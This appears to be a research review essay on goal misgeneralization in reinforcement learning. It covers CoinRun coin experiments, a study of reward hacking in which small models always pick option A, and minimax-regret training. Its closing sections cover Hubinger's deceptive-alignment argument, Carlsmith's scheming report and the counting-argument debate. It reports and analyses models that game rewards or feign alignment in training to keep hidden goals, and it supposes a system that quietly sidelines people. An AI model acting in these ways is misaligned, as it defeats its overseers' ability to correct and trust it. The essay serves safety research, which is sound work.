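
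Counting collected coins is a poor test of whether an agent is seeking the coin, because the coin often lies on its route. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent made no effort to reach the coin and continued to the right after passing it.

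More varied training levels reduce the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level also went for coins anywhere else in the level.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a similar test for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned mathematics problems into four-option questions and rewarded models for choosing the right option, which was always A. When they then shuffled the options, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, compared with 67% for a model trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training.

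Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. According to another language model used as a judge, the written reasoning supported the right option but the model chose a wrong one in about 66% of all the three-billion-weight model's answers. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, gave only 19%. Further training on shuffled options helped some models more than others, and two of the three 1.5-billion-weight runs still chose A afterwards on about 84% of questions about other subjects.

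### What changes when reward replaces labels

In supervised learning, the label gives the right answer whatever the network outputs, but an agent learns only about the actions it tries. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model also shapes the data it is trained on. For example, an agent that always goes to the end of the level mostly collects more experience of doing so.

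This can make a goal hard to change, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, only one of which earns a reward of 1. Let p be the probability of the rewarded action and s the network's score for it, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the network is trained on a label for that action, cross-entropy pushes s up with strength 1 − p. If it is trained on the reward instead, the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to s is p(1 − p).

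| Probability of the better action | Push from a label | Push from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the agent is confidently wrong, training on the correct label produces an average gradient about a thousand times as large as training on reward does, because the agent tries the better action only once in a thousand episodes.

When the agent is confidently right, the two pushes are nearly equal and shrink in the same way, so the margin theorems might have a counterpart in a task this simple. They don't directly apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, because they assume a fixed set of examples with one right answer each, while an agent's situations change with its policy and several actions may be equally good. Many training methods also reward some randomness in the agent's choices, which keeps the scores from growing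 without limit.

### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts which goals it pursues in new situations. They trained 298 agents to find an object in a small maze. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Each training stage lasted three million steps and rewarded one kind of object, and most agents had two stages. Some mazes also contained an unrewarded object as a distraction.

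They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, which included objects with a new colour or shape.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distractions, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determined the chance of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The choices could have been less consistent, because these agents had only seen one object at a time before.

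Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents also kept some of their preference for features rewarded in the first stage, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If both stages rewarded the same feature, that feature became more valuable and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model that has only ten variables, one for each colour and shape. Each stage changes the variables until the rewarded object reaches a target value, and the variables for more salient features change more. If a stage runs to completion, the model makes the smallest change to its variables that reaches the target. Gradient descent on a linear model with a squared loss similarly tends to reach the solution closest to its starting weights.

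Suppose the target is 10, and shape gets 80% of any increase and colour 20%. The model then gives these values:

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Red cross, then black cross | Trained on black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

After training on red crosses, a black cross already has a value of 8, so the second stage adds only 2. Black gains 0.4 of this instead of the 2 it would have gained without the first stage. If the stages are reversed, black ends at 2 and red at 0.4, so the agent would prefer a black ring to a red one.

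The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Its 57 settings are the same for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. Brown and Young fitted the settings to agents with one stage of training and successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

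The researchers trained each agent with only one seed, so these results don't show how much the outcome depends on the seed. The role of shape may also be specific to these networks and mazes. In *What shapes feature representations?*, colour was easier than shape to read from image networks. A developer would probably have to measure which features are salient in each new setting.

### Moving from simple policies to better ones

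Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the LLC, a measure of how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks, to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that the free energy is roughly

F = nG + λ log n,

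where n is the number of episodes, G the regret and λ the LLC. As with labels, the formula favours simple policies while n is small and better ones once n is large enough. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds, for example, if every action has a predictable result and the network can represent the best policy.

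They tested the idea with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In one set of 25 runs, the cheese was at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages:

| What the mouse does | Average LLC |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so without a detour | 126 |
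| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each change, the regret fell sharply and the LLC rose. If training had stopped during the middle stage, the agent would have competently gone to the wrong place, even though the cheese was somewhere else in most training episodes. In this case, more training corrected the goal. Some agents skipped the middle stage when the cheese was more often at a random location and later rewards counted for more.

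The LLC also drifted down late in training while the policy barely changed, so a change in the LLC doesn't necessarily mean the goal changed.

The formula gives a rough idea of how long a simpler policy might last. If going to the corner had 0.01 more regret than going to the cheese, the measured LLCs would favour the corner until about 250,000 episodes. But Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent follows the formula, so this number is only an illustration.

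When the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. The regret term then cancels, and the formula favours the policy with the lower LLC. Agents trained this way learn to go to the corner, which fits the LLCs in the table, although Elliott and colleagues measured those on a mixture of levels.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

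Developers can also change which goal an agent learns by changing the levels it trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and pursuing the wrong goal loses reward in only 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average reward could produce it. That agent might fail in almost every level in deployment if most of those levels are separating ones.

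Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and trains the agent on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent gets within ε of the best possible result of this training, its regret is at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. This is because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the best possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst mixture, and therefore on every mixture.

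Real adversaries are less thorough, so the researchers tested several of them in three maze games. They varied the share of separating levels from zero to 10%, with the smallest nonzero share at 0.001%. The share that ordinary training needed depended on the game. It was about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, and Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun.

In the mouse-and-cheese game, every minimax-regret method worked at a share of 1%. The best method made edited copies of difficult levels and was given the value of the highest possible reward in each level. It avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

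Developers usually don't know the highest possible reward, so an adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best result in each level. This failed in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. Agents rarely happened to do well in the separating levels, so their estimated regret was too low, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

When there were no separating levels at the start, the method worked only if its edits could create some. The reward also has to be correct in those levels. If both conditions hold, developers don't need to know the wrong goal in advance, because the adversary only has to find levels where the agent does badly.

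### Why training might produce a deceptive goal

Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers a goal that earns full reward even in levels chosen by such an adversary. A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal of its own and understands that it is in training. It does what the developers want so that training won't change its goal, which it intends to pursue later. Because it behaves like an aligned model throughout training, which of the two models training produces depends on inductive bias.

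Hubinger compares it with two kinds of aligned model. One has the intended goal built in, while the other tries to work out what the developers want and do it. Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that all three models come to understand the intended goal perfectly.

Suppose the goal a model learns depends heavily on the path of training. Early on, the model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin. Improving these substitutes brings smaller and smaller gains, so Hubinger expects the model to understand its training before its goals are exact. Training would then need many separate corrections to perfect either a built-in goal or a pointer to what the developers want, but it might need only a small change to turn a rough goal into a long-term one. A model with a long-term goal would have a reason to do whatever training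 rewards, so further training would no longer correct that goal.

In Brown and Young's experiments, early preferences persisted and slowed the learning of new ones, which supports one part of this argument. But their agents didn't understand that they were being trained, so the experiments don't test the step from a rough goal to deception. Hubinger also says the argument is weaker if the intended goal is simple, such as predicting text, because a model could learn it exactly before it understands its training.

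Hubinger leans slightly toward the view that training finds much the same solution whatever path it takes, partly because of grokking. If so, the three models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals, since they all need the same knowledge and the same ability to plan. The intended goal may take a long description, but a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including one that is very simple to describe. Its advantage should therefore grow as the intended goal becomes more complex. However, a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to work out that it should cooperate, and Hubinger counts this against deception if training favours faster computations.

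A deceptive model's advantage in simplicity may also be smaller than it looks. The model still has to find the intended goal in its knowledge and connect that goal to its actions, much as a model that tries to do what the developers want does.

Elliott and colleagues' results are some evidence that reinforcement learning favours simpler policies, but their agents switched from simpler policies to others that earned more reward. A deceptive model would earn as much reward as an aligned one, so which one training favours would depend on the complexity of their policies. A policy whose goal is short to describe in words does not necessarily have a low LLC, and the parentheses task suggested that what counts as simple can depend on the network.

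### Does it help to count goals?

Joe Carlsmith made a related argument in a 2023 report on scheming, his term for this kind of deception. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have many different goals. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which we should take scheming seriously because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, unless we have some reason to think training avoids them.

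In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on all new data. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to most of the other hundred million or so problems, yet the network generalised. Training clearly doesn't select at random from the functions that fit.

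They also question whether a network has a separate goal that could be swapped for another while the rest stays the same. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming emerges on its own.

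Critics in the discussion under the essay say that Belrose and Pope should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions get a larger share of that count, so networks should generalise to new sums. But the count could still favour schemers, because almost any goal would lead a model already capable of long-term deception to give the right answers in training. The argument therefore depends on how closely training resembles drawing weights at random, and experiments on volume have produced mixed results on that question.

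The CoinRun results support Belrose and Pope against the plain version of the counting argument. With 2% of coins moved, the agents learned to go for the coin, even though a huge number of strange rules would still have fitted the training levels. The results are much weaker evidence against the critics' version, because those agents could not have schemed. Brown and Young's consistent scores show that a short list of preferences can summarise an agent's choices, but they don't settle the dispute about goals, because this is compatible with the view that goals are only descriptions.

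A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and choose a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the method we use to choose it. A count of goals likewise depends on how we describe the possible goals.

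One critic objected that goals people would like are rare under almost any description. The post's writer replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The writer accepts that counting possible goals gives some evidence, but thinks it gives weaker evidence the further it is from how systems are trained. This seems right, and it makes the details of training more important than the number of possible goals.

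### Whether alignment needs a theory of generalisation

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that making AI systems safe requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, but a simpler substitute may handle most training inputs. The free-energy formula implies that training could favour the substitute even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and then sideline them without openly disobeying.

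Developers have built today's AI by trial and error, with little theory of this kind, but that approach may not always be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare it to the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but fatal accidents followed as they raised the pressures and temperatures, and they needed a theory of heat to make the engines safe.

Another objection is that the theory may be impossible to develop, so researchers should focus on policy and on safeguards for deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but point out that researchers have already used fairly simple tools to find interpretable structure in large language models.

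The coin experiments give some support to trial and error, because moving a few coins corrected the goal without any theory of the network. But the researchers knew that the coin's position separated the two goals, and they could easily add levels with moved coins to training. The inputs that would separate a deceptive model's goal from the intended one are situations in which the model believes training can no longer correct it, and developers may find it very hard to create those convincingly during training.
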